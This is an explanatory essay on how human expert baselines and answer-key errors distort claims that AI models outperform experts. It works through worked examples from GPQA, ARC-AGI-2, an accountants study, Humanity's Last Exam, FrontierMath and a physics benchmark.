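Nearly everyone in the table had a doctorate or was working towards one, so "PhD-level" could describe any score from 21.9% to 81.2%. A model that scored 75% would have beaten OpenAI's experts by about 5 points and lost to the original experts by about 6. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 was the first model to surpass the experts the company had recruited, but added that this didn't make o1 more capable than a person with a PhD in all respects.

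The highest and lowest of these scores, 81.2% and 21.9%, were affected by how the questions were chosen, because they come from the same people whose answers were used to choose them. According to insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that tracks results on the benchmark, the 198 Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

The selection lowered the non-experts' score for the same reason that models' early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were so low. Suppose three stable hands guess blindly at 1,000 four-option questions about horses and average 25%. If the veterinary college keeps only the questions that at least two of the three got wrong, about 844 remain, and the stable hands' average on those is about 17%. GPQA's non-experts also scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing. On the wider set of questions before this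 selection, they had scored 34% with unrestricted web access, according to labindex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks.

The selection raised the experts' score in the same way. Suppose two vets each have a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, and the college keeps only the questions that both got right. Those two vets score 100% on the resulting exam, while two new vets of the same ability would still score 65%. GPQA's experts scored 65% on the wider set and 81.2% on Diamond. Their Diamond score was below 100% presumably because the set includes some questions that an expert first got wrong but whose answer the expert accepted after reading the explanation.

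OpenAI's 69.7% is probably the fairer baseline, because its experts' answers weren't used to choose the questions. It is also slightly higher than 65%, as we would expect if the selection removed some confusing or faulty questions. But the two groups of experts may have differed in effort, or in how well their specialties matched the questions, so selection might not explain the whole gap between 81.2% and 69.7%. Leading models now score about 94%, above all three expert scores. The choice of baseline mattered most when models scored in the 70s.

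### How the counting rule changes a baseline

Some well-known human scores are estimates or come from only one person. The MMLU paper presents its expert figure of 89.8% as an estimate, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table of human baselines lists it beside scores that people achieved. For MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the table lists 40% for one computer science PhD student and 90% for one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. A model that scored 60% would beat the student but not the medallist, and neither person's score shows how a typical mathematician would do.

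When several people take a test, researchers also have to decide how to combine their answers. The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, lists a "human panel" at 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post about the benchmark, explains that for every task, at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The 100% is therefore not any one person's score. About nine or ten people tried each task, and on the 120 tasks used for the leaderboard, an average of 4.8 succeeded. That is an individual success rate of about 53% if nine people tried each task, or 48% if ten did.

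A panel can score highly under this rule even when its individual members don't. If ten vets each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, at least two of them will be right on about 99% of the questions. If the organisers then drop the few questions that fewer than two vets answered correctly, the panel's score rises to 100%, while a typical vet still gets about half of the remaining questions right. ARC-AGI-2's designers filtered their tasks this way, and more than 300 of the tasks they tried out had fewer than two solvers.

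The leaderboard's human score of 98% for the older ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score on 100 tasks, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is a panel's. The higher figure doesn't mean the newer puzzles are easier for people, as the designers made them harder. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, 47 points below the panel and about level with the average participant.

The 53% figure might understate what the participants could do with more time and a reason to persist. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, on top of a fee for attending, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks and looking for easy ones.

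FrontierMath's human score of 35% also combines many people's work. About 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists competed in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and the 35% counts every problem that any team solved. The average team must have scored less, unless all the teams solved the same problems. But specialists may need hours for a single research-level problem, so the time limit probably lowered the score. It is therefore unclear whether 35% overstates or understates what mathematicians can do.

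*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, with at least two people attempting each task. Suppose two equally good experts each have an equal chance of scoring 50 or 70 on a task. Each expert averages 60, but the better of their two scores averages 65. The gap grows as more people attempt each task, so a benchmark with ten experts per task would have a higher baseline than one with two, even if all the experts were equally able.

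TasteVal also did an unusual amount to help its experts do well. It recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. The experts used Claude Opus 4.8 to write their code, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. ABC-Bench banned AI help, checked screenshots to enforce the ban, and used the experts' average score as the baseline. Both the average and the best attempt are defensible baselines. The average shows whether a system is as good as a typical expert, while the best attempt suits someone who would otherwise ask several experts and keep the best result.

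### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

In October 2026 Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, published a direct comparison between AI models and licensed professionals. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants averaging about five and a half years' experience (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). All were certified public accountants, meaning they held the main US accounting licence. They worked on four scenarios in which a company closes its books at the end of the month. For each scenario, an accountant had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

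The accountants averaged about 37%, with results ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Each requirement met cost $0.21 with Claude and $10.35 with an accountant, at the median US wage for the profession. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

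Models had improved quickly. GPT-4o scored near 0% on these tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

The accountants' average of 37% doesn't measure how accurate they are at work, because the tasks were simplified versions of ones from APEX-Accounting, which were designed to make AI models fail. The tasks contained realistic but well-hidden requirements that built on one another, so an accountant who missed one number could get many later answers wrong despite using the right method. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. The people who wrote the tasks had expected junior accountants to score 30% and mid-level accountants 55%.

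With only 12 people, the average is also uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error for an average is:

margin = t × s / √n

- n is the number of people, here 12.
- s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the accountants' scores differ from one another.
- t is a multiplier that depends on the number of people, and is 2.20 for a sample of 12.

Barton's summary gives the range of results but no standard deviation, so the table below uses three assumed values. The last is about the largest possible if the accountants averaged 37% and all scored between 0% and 90%.

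| Assumed standard deviation | Margin of error | Likely average for similar accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 10 points | 27% to 47% |
| 25 points | 16 points | 21% to 53% |
| 46 points | 29 points | 8% to 66% |

Even in the most extreme case, an average of 100% is far outside the range, so a small sample can't explain Claude's lead on these four tasks. The margin matters more for weaker models. With a standard deviation of 25 points, we couldn't be confident that a model that scored 45% was better than the average junior accountant. For the same reason, we can't be sure when models overtook accountants.

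The margin is also valid only if the 12 were a random sample of junior accountants. It accounts for uncertainty from the choice of people, but not from the choice of tasks. Four tasks are a small sample of accounting, and a different four might have produced a different average.

Claude beat every accountant in the study, but beating so few people is weak evidence that it is above the 99th percentile. A system exactly at the 90th percentile of all junior accountants would beat 12 randomly chosen ones 28% of the time, since 0.9¹² is about 0.28. Mercor would have needed 29 accountants to bring that chance below 5%, and about 300 to rule out the 99th percentile in the same way. Claude's perfect scores do make it likely that it would beat nearly any junior accountant on these tasks. Few benchmarks have baselines large enough to apply the DeepMind levels above "Expert".

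More experienced accountants might also have done better. According to Mercor (2026), the people who wrote and solved the tasks in the full APEX-Accounting benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience, about twice the average for the accountants in the study. The full benchmark is also harder for models, with a top score of 71.5% on its 100 tasks in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. The 100% on simplified tasks therefore can't be treated as a result on the full benchmark, nor the accountants' 37% as its human baseline.

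Barton writes that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable. The tasks tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely, which models do especially well. They left out talking to clients and working out which questions to ask. This fits Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise. The study is good evidence that Claude Opus 5 is better than junior accountants at one structured part of their work, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

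Mercor recruits experts for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret the result. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. Barton argues that benchmarks should now move towards tasks that no single person could complete, some of which take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor would profit from the demand for those experts. This interest is no reason to think the scores are wrong, and Barton discusses the study's limits openly. But Mercor chose the tasks, the accountants and the marking, so it would be useful for a group without a stake in the result to repeat the study with more people.

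### What a human baseline needs to report

The accountants study is better documented than many. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support reliable comparisons between people and AI, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. Only about a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' audit included a human comparison, so sound comparisons must be rare.

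Wei and colleagues used research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write the checklist for their review. It covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. The baselines above have problems at each of these stages. Having too few participants is a design problem, and paying people in a way that encourages them to skip hard puzzles is a problem with how the test is carried out. Listing a panel's combined result next to one person's score without disclosing the difference is a reporting problem.

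*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who include a human baseline to state at least how many people took part and what qualifications they had. In a fuller report, developers also explain how they recruited the participants. If all the experts came from one research group, developers must disclose this, because people who trained together may share strengths and gaps.

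The standard also recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of participants. This calculation estimates how many people a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose a model scores 45% and the true average for accountants is 37%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A study would need about 77 accountants to have an 80% chance of detecting that 8-point difference. Mercor's 12 participants were enough only because the gap turned out to be large.

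Burnell and colleagues add that people and AI systems should work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. This is sometimes difficult because, for example, an accountant gets tired after three hours, and a model can attempt a task 20 times without remembering the earlier attempts. Researchers can describe the differences they can't remove.

Much of this information fits in a sentence. For example, "Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on four simplified month-end tasks, on which 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience averaged 37% without AI" tells readers which experts Claude outperformed and on which tasks. "Claude Opus 5 outperforms human experts at accounting" is shorter but omits these details.

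## Wrong answer keys and the highest score a test can register

Wrong answer keys can undermine the first of the four steps from a score to expertise, even when the human baseline is good. They made little difference to scores when models got 5% or 10% on the hardest exams, but models now answer most of those questions correctly, and wrong keys could explain many of the marks they still lose.

### What wrong keys do to a score

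Suppose a veterinary college writes 100 short-answer questions about horses, and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A system that answers all 100 correctly scores 90%. This is the exam's score ceiling, the score a perfect solver would get.

A less knowledgeable system can pick up a few marks on the faulty questions by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key. Its expected score is:

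score = (1 − ρ)a + ρm

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of questions with a wrong key.
- a is the share of the sound questions that the system gets right.
- m is the probability that its answer matches a wrong key.

If 10% of the horse questions have wrong answer keys, a system that correctly answers 80% of the other questions and matches 5% of the wrong keys would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5%.

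The formula can also estimate a model's ability from its reported score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools. The table shows what that score would imply about its ability if the model matched 5% of the wrong keys.

| Share of wrong keys (ρ) | Highest score possible when m is 5% | Sound questions answered correctly (a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 74% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 82% |
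| 20% | 81% | 92% |

This is only an illustration, because we don't know ρ or m for this result. Depending on their values, the same 74.2% could come from a system that misses one sound question in four or one in twelve.

If more than about 27% of the keys were wrong, a system that matched only 5% of the wrong ones couldn't score 74.2%. A score above the expected maximum suggests that a system is reproducing the key's mistakes, perhaps because it has seen the answers. HLE's answers are public, and a model with web search might find some of them. If Fable 5.2 matched half of the wrong keys, it would have correctly answered only 80% of the questions whose keys were right, even if 20% of all keys were wrong.

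### Why hard exams collect wrong keys

HLE's organisers kept questions that leading models failed. When a question's answer key is wrong, a model is nearly always marked wrong, even if its answer is correct, so this filter removes sound questions and leaves faulty ones in.

Suppose the 70,000 attempts that the organisers logged were all separate questions, and 5% of them had wrong keys. Nearly all of these 3,500 faulty questions would stump the models and so pass the filter. About 13,000 questions passed in total, so the filter would have raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to roughly 27%.

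The 5% is hypothetical, and many of the real attempts were new versions of earlier questions. But filtering concentrates the faulty questions whatever their starting share, and does so more as the models used for filtering improve. If those models could answer 95% of the sound questions, only 3,325 sound questions would survive alongside the 3,500 faulty ones, and more than half of the exam would be faulty.

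Expert review can remove most of the wrong keys if it is thorough enough. To bring their share from 27% back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch about six of every seven without discarding any sound questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. An error missed by the specialist who wrote the question is hard to find in that time.

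### What auditors found in Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published the first large audit of HLE in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that the audit covered the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. A FutureHouse agent and independent specialists compared each official answer with published research. They found that papers directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The literature supported about half, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

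One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that scientists have only ever made five atoms of it, that it would probably be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model can get a question like this wrong even if it is good at chemistry.

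Checking whether published research contradicts an answer key is a reasonable test of the key, but an imperfect one, because papers can be out of date and a specialist may know this before anyone has published a correction. The organisers then ran their own check on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every question that even one expert objected to would have raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

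The rule for counting objections can make a large difference even when every answer is right. If three reviewers check a sound question and each has an independent 5% chance of objecting by mistake, at least one will object 14% of the time, but two or more will do so less than 1% of the time. However, a strict majority rule can miss real errors, because it can overrule the only reviewer who knows the subject well.

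Zhai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, while several AI models made eight attempts at it. Staff experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the staff experts approved repaired versions of 1,143. They left the remaining 689 as uncertain, because settling them would have required unstated assumptions or knowledge the reviewers lacked, or because experts still disagreed.

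In one medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The listed answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The reviewers changed it to the midbrain, where the nerve begins. Plainly incorrect answers like this one were the most common fault in the answer keys in all five fields where the reviewers made corrections.

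Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on marks, so not every repair corrected a wrong key. Zhai and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving several models the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts at each question. In the table, "changed questions" are those in which the reviewers altered the question or the answer.

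| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. The order of the models stayed the same, as it did when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, so the faulty key distorted the scores much more than the ranking.

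These figures also give a rough value for ρ. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only set. The gains of most other models give nearly the same share. Before the repairs, the models matched the official answers on 8% to 20% of these questions, which suggests that the 5% used for m above is somewhat low.

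If ρ is 26% and m is 20%, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% would mean it answered about 93% of the sound questions correctly. That seems high, since Claude Opus 5.5 scores only 68% on HLE-Diamond, though without tools. Fable 5.2 may have matched more of the wrong keys than earlier models did, or the repairs may have changed some answers that were already right.

The models also scored higher on the repaired questions than on those the reviewers left unchanged. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the repaired questions, and the table implies that it scored about 40% on the unchanged ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the scores were about 43% and 24%. We would expect this if the filter let in easy questions because their keys were wrong. The unchanged set also includes the uncertain questions, which may still contain errors that lower scores. A more troubling explanation is that the reviewers, who could see the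 models' answers, sometimes changed the key to bring it closer to those answers.

Wrong answer keys also distort measurements of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the changed questions, the typical gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 points after the repairs. A model that gives a right answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Some of the overconfidence that HLE's organisers found in earlier models probably came from errors in the key, though a gap of 28 points is still large.

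### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to get an answer key right, because its answers don't depend on changing evidence or professional opinion.

A full human review found errors in a higher share of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June that the audit had addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. Every model's score went up, but rankings stayed similar.

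The effect was greatest on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI corrected 12 of its 50 problems and removed seven, so 38% had been faulty. A perfect solver who matched none of the wrong keys would have scored about 62% on the old version. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-6 Astra later scored 98%, both higher than the original exam could have registered.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to 73% only because the test changed. A reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had become twice as good at research mathematics.

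Epoch AI normally reports scores on its private problems, and two of the Tier 4 problems are public. If the same two were public before the audit, GPT-5.5 solved 17 of 48 private problems before it and 30 of 41 after. That is 13 more correct answers, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems, so GPT-5.5 must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had missed the first time.

A high success rate on the corrected problems would not be surprising, because an AI-assisted review finds errors most easily in problems that AI can solve. If several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a mathematician has a reason to recheck it. Nothing prompts that check when no model can make progress on a problem, so the hardest problems may still contain errors that nobody will notice until a model solves them.

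Outsiders could not have done this audit, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems to limit contamination. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check HLE because its questions and answers are public. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is another reason to want independent checks.

### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

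A recent test in physics suggests that experts sometimes need a model's help to find their own mistakes, even when they have plenty of time. Better reviewing by experts alone may therefore not be enough to correct wrong answer keys.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 research-level problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem had an unpublished answer that contributors could verify and a model couldn't easily guess. Some problems came from the contributors' own notes, but more often a contributor changed the conditions of a calculation in a recent paper, for example from five dimensions to four. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, but a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would take much longer.

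The researchers didn't reject problems for being solvable by AI, which would have raised the share with wrong answer keys. They also specified values for the quantities in each formula and asked for a number, because the same formula can be written in very different ways and an AI marker may not recognise that two versions are equal.

Each agent tried each problem once and could search the web and run code. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average of under $3 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, got 27 and 21.

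Astra's initial score was too low because the answer key had errors in several problems. Chandra and colleagues first marked Astra's answers to these problems wrong, then went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems. In each case, the specialist found a subtle error in the original solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

*TheoPhysEval* doesn't give the number of corrected solutions, but suppose there were four. On the original key, Astra would have scored 90% and the specialists, whose own answers made up the key, would have scored 100%. On the corrected key, Astra scores 98% and the specialists' first answers score 92%, so the original key would have made the model appear to be behind the experts when it was ahead of them.

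When an exam's answer key comes from one group of experts, the exam marks their answers correct even when they are wrong. A system that knows more than they do loses a mark each time it answers correctly where the key is wrong. Such an exam can show that a system has nearly caught up with those experts, but not that it has overtaken them, unless someone corrects the key.

Even Astra's one remaining failure is debatable. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". No other model solved it. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, and the researchers accepted more than one answer to each.

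These results are strong evidence that the best models can match specialists at well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues also suggest that some models may have surpassed the best human researchers at this. That is harder to establish from the same data, because no physicist took the problems as a test, and a contributor may check a benchmark problem less carefully than a calculation for a journal. Some contributors also used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the answer key isn't entirely independent of the AI systems it is used to grade.

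### Who can correct the key

As models improve, a disagreement between a model and the answer key becomes more likely to come from an error in the key. Suppose 5 of the college's 100 answers are wrong, and no system ever matches a wrong answer. A system that answers half of the other 95 questions correctly will disagree with the key about 52 times, and the key will be wrong in 5 of those cases. A system that answers 98% of them correctly will disagree about 7 times, and the key will still be wrong in 5.

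Strong models are therefore very useful for finding errors in answer keys. An auditor who had to recheck 52 disputed answers in 2024 might now have only seven to recheck, most of them real mistakes in the key. But auditors may also be tempted to skip the recheck and accept the model's answers. If the college did this, it would correct five wrong answers in the key and replace two correct ones with wrong ones. The model would then score 100%, but only because the college had changed the key to match the model's answers.

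Experts can often avoid this, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* missed their own errors but could recognise them once somebody pointed to the disputed result. Someone who couldn't have found the right number can still follow a derivation line by line, or run a simulation, to see which answer it supports. In mathematics, a computer-checked proof can settle the matter without relying on anyone's judgement.

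Answers in other subjects are harder to check. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought independent reviewers could reproduce a result. In other fields, they marked questions as uncertain when they couldn't verify the answer. Reviewers were unsure of the answer to about two-thirds or more of the engineering and humanities questions that didn't pass the first check. If a model and a historian disagree about one of these questions, there may be nobody who can tell which is right.

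Repairs can also go wrong when everyone involved is competent. One HLE question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers must determine how often the larger model should accept the drafts if both models are the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has seen lower rates in practice might reasonably prefer the original answer. The new answer is closer to the textbook one, and so probably closer to the one a model would give.

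Zhai and colleagues were aware of the risk. AI models suggested some of the repairs, but human experts made the final decisions, and the reviewers did not treat agreement among models as proof of a correct answer. This is sensible, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which was tested, so it had an interest in the outcome. That model's score rose by 8 points on the whole exam and 34 on the changed questions. Its competitors made similar gains, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

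The choice of which answers to recheck can also bias an audit. Suppose ten of the college's keys are wrong and a system happens to match three of them. If the college rechecks only the questions that the system "missed", it will fix seven keys and leave the three that give the system undeserved marks. *TheoPhysEval* describes rechecks of answers first marked wrong, but not of answers marked right. The bias is probably small there, because two solvers rarely arrive at the same wrong number by chance. It could be larger on a multiple-choice exam, or if the question's author and the model both relied on the same mistaken paper.

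Two precautions would help with most of these problems. Reviewers could solve a disputed question themselves before seeing either the model's answer or the key. They could also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree. Both precautions take a lot of expert time, and few experts will be willing to do this for an exam when the problems take days to solve.

### When every leading model reaches the ceiling

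Correcting the key raises the ceiling, but good models soon reach the new one. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 widely used text benchmarks to see how many had reached saturation. They compared the scores of the best model and the fifth best, s₁ and s₅, on a benchmark with n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

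SE is the uncertainty in the gap between the two models' scores, and R is the gap relative to SE. The saturation index S runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small. On a horse exam with 100 questions, scores of 95% and 90% give an S of about 0.83, while scores of 74% and 40% give about 0.07. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

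"Nearly half" is a fair summary of their result, but the figure depends on how they measured uncertainty. Their formula divides by √n where a standard calculation would divide by n, so an exam with 100 questions counts as if it had only ten. They did this to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the standard calculation, the horse exam with scores of 95% and 90% would have an S of only 0.16. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the standard calculation, just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed.

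A high S also doesn't mean that models have mastered a subject, because five models that all score 30% are as hard to tell apart as five that all score 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first situation stagnation and say it is often hard to distinguish from saturation because a benchmark's true ceiling is unknown. If 10% of the keys are wrong, five models that all score 89% are almost at the top of the scale, but a reader would think they still had 11 points to gain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination.

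Keeping the questions private didn't seem to prevent saturation, though only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show much. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula, in which more questions reduce the margin of uncertainty and lower S. The lower saturation is also a real advantage, because a longer exam can detect smaller differences.

A saturated exam can still provide information if researchers look at how models reached their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of models' work, from questions that both models had answered correctly, to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. The judge's predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every new model the average rating from the previous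 half-year. That baseline is easy to beat. The method may also fail when a new kind of system appears, since judges from late 2024 underestimated the first models trained to reason at length. But the results suggest that two models with perfect scores can differ visibly in ability.

The same limit applies to comparisons between AI systems and people. Suppose a good vet can answer 99% of the questions that any vet could write, and an AI system can answer all of them, plus a thousand others that no vet can answer. On a 100-question exam with five wrong answers in its key, the vet scores about 94% and the system 95%. The thousand questions that would show the difference aren't on the exam, because nobody at the college could have written the key for them.

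A short exam also can't reliably distinguish between high success rates. Astra's 49 correct answers out of 50 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to 99.9%. At 89%, it would fail one such problem in nine and may be no better than a careful specialist, while at 99.9% it would fail one in a thousand and would probably be better than any physicist. Telling these rates apart would take hundreds more problems, each with an answer key more reliable than the experts who wrote the first fifty.

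Benchmark designers can avoid this limit by asking questions that nobody has answered yet, provided they can check the answers without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives AI systems 68 open mathematical problems and uses a computer program to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems that mathematicians had left open, though its score of 3% would be terrible on an ordinary exam.

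## What is lost when every answer must be checkable

A computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have written, but most professions produce little that a computer can check this way. A recent Surge AI test of AI systems on tax work shows what checkable questions tend to leave out. A homeowner who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Sellers in the United States can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit if they lived in the property for at least two of the previous five years, and she would meet this condition on either date. That answer is easy to mark, but a good adviser would also warn her that she stops meeting the condition around the end of August 2027, in case the sale is delayed. In five attempts each, OpenAI's Astra never mentioned this deadline and Anthropic's Opus always did.

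If an examiner asked for the deadline, a computer could mark the answer. But the model would then know from the question that there was a deadline to look for, and noticing it was the hard part. A vet called to a horse that won't eat has to work out whether the trouble is its teeth, its gut or its new stable, which of two conflicting blood tests to believe, and whether surgery is worth the risk for an old animal. An examiner who asks which drug to give the same horse has usually settled most of these questions already.

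The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) accepted this loss when they barred open-ended questions so that they could mark thousands of questions automatically. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* expresses the hope that the exam will hasten a move to benchmarks of "more dynamic and open-ended AI capabilities".

Zhai and colleagues repaired exam questions only in fields where reviewers could reproduce a result, so the 1,811 questions they certified probably lean even more towards mathematics and science than the original exam did. They kept the uncertain questions in a separate set, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might settle it.

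### Six ways to check an answer

A short answer that matches a key is only one kind of evidence of good work. The table lists six kinds, what each can certify, and what happens when an AI system becomes better than whoever is checking it.

| Means of checking | What a pass certifies | When the AI is better than the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | The answer agrees with the key | Fails where the key is wrong or nobody knows the answer |
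| A program's tests | The program behaves correctly in the cases tried | Still works for those cases, but misses faults that nobody thought to test |
| Computer-checked proof | The theorem follows from the axioms | Still works, if people have stated the theorem correctly |
| Rubric | The work meets a list of requirements | Works only for merits and faults that the experts foresaw |
| Expert preference | Experts like the work better than an alternative | Works while experts can still recognise the better work |
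| Later outcome | Events turned out well | Still works, but slowly, and luck affects the result |

Tests can show that a program works even if no human programmer could have written it. If a new sorting program correctly sorts a million lists in half the usual time, it is faster on those lists, whoever wrote it. But the tests may miss other faults, as ordinary tests would have in the FrontierCode task about warnings.

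A rubric can cover problems that nobody has solved, because experts may know what a good solution must contain before they know the solution. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark built on this idea. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished research direction from their own work, with a list of conditions a follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

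Failing such a rubric is more informative than passing it would be, because a good paper must meet all the conditions, but a dull one could meet them too. An agent could also lose marks for a discovery that made one of the conditions pointless.

Experts can choose between two answers without foreseeing what a good answer will contain. In GDPval's blind comparisons, graders only had to recognise the better piece of work. This can fail when the AI's work relies on knowledge the graders lack. A vet comparing two treatment plans might mark down the better one because she has never heard of the drug interaction it avoids.

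Measuring outcomes avoids this problem, since whether a horse recovers doesn't depend on what the vet thinks of the plan. But comparing outcomes takes many cases. If 80% of horses recovered under the vets' plans and 85% under an AI system's, the veterinary college would have to follow about 900 horses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For advice on a child's education or a company's strategy, the outcome might take ten years to appear, and by then nobody would still be using the same AI system.

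### Proofs that go beyond expert knowledge

Mathematics provides the best argument for checkable tasks. Lean, a widely used proof checker, goes through a proof written in a formal language one step at a time and accepts a step only if fixed rules allow it to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the idea behind the proof, so Lean, unlike a panel of experts, is as reliable for a proof that baffles every mathematician as for a textbook exercise. A computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved, would therefore be much better evidence of ability beyond the experts' than any score on an exam they wrote.

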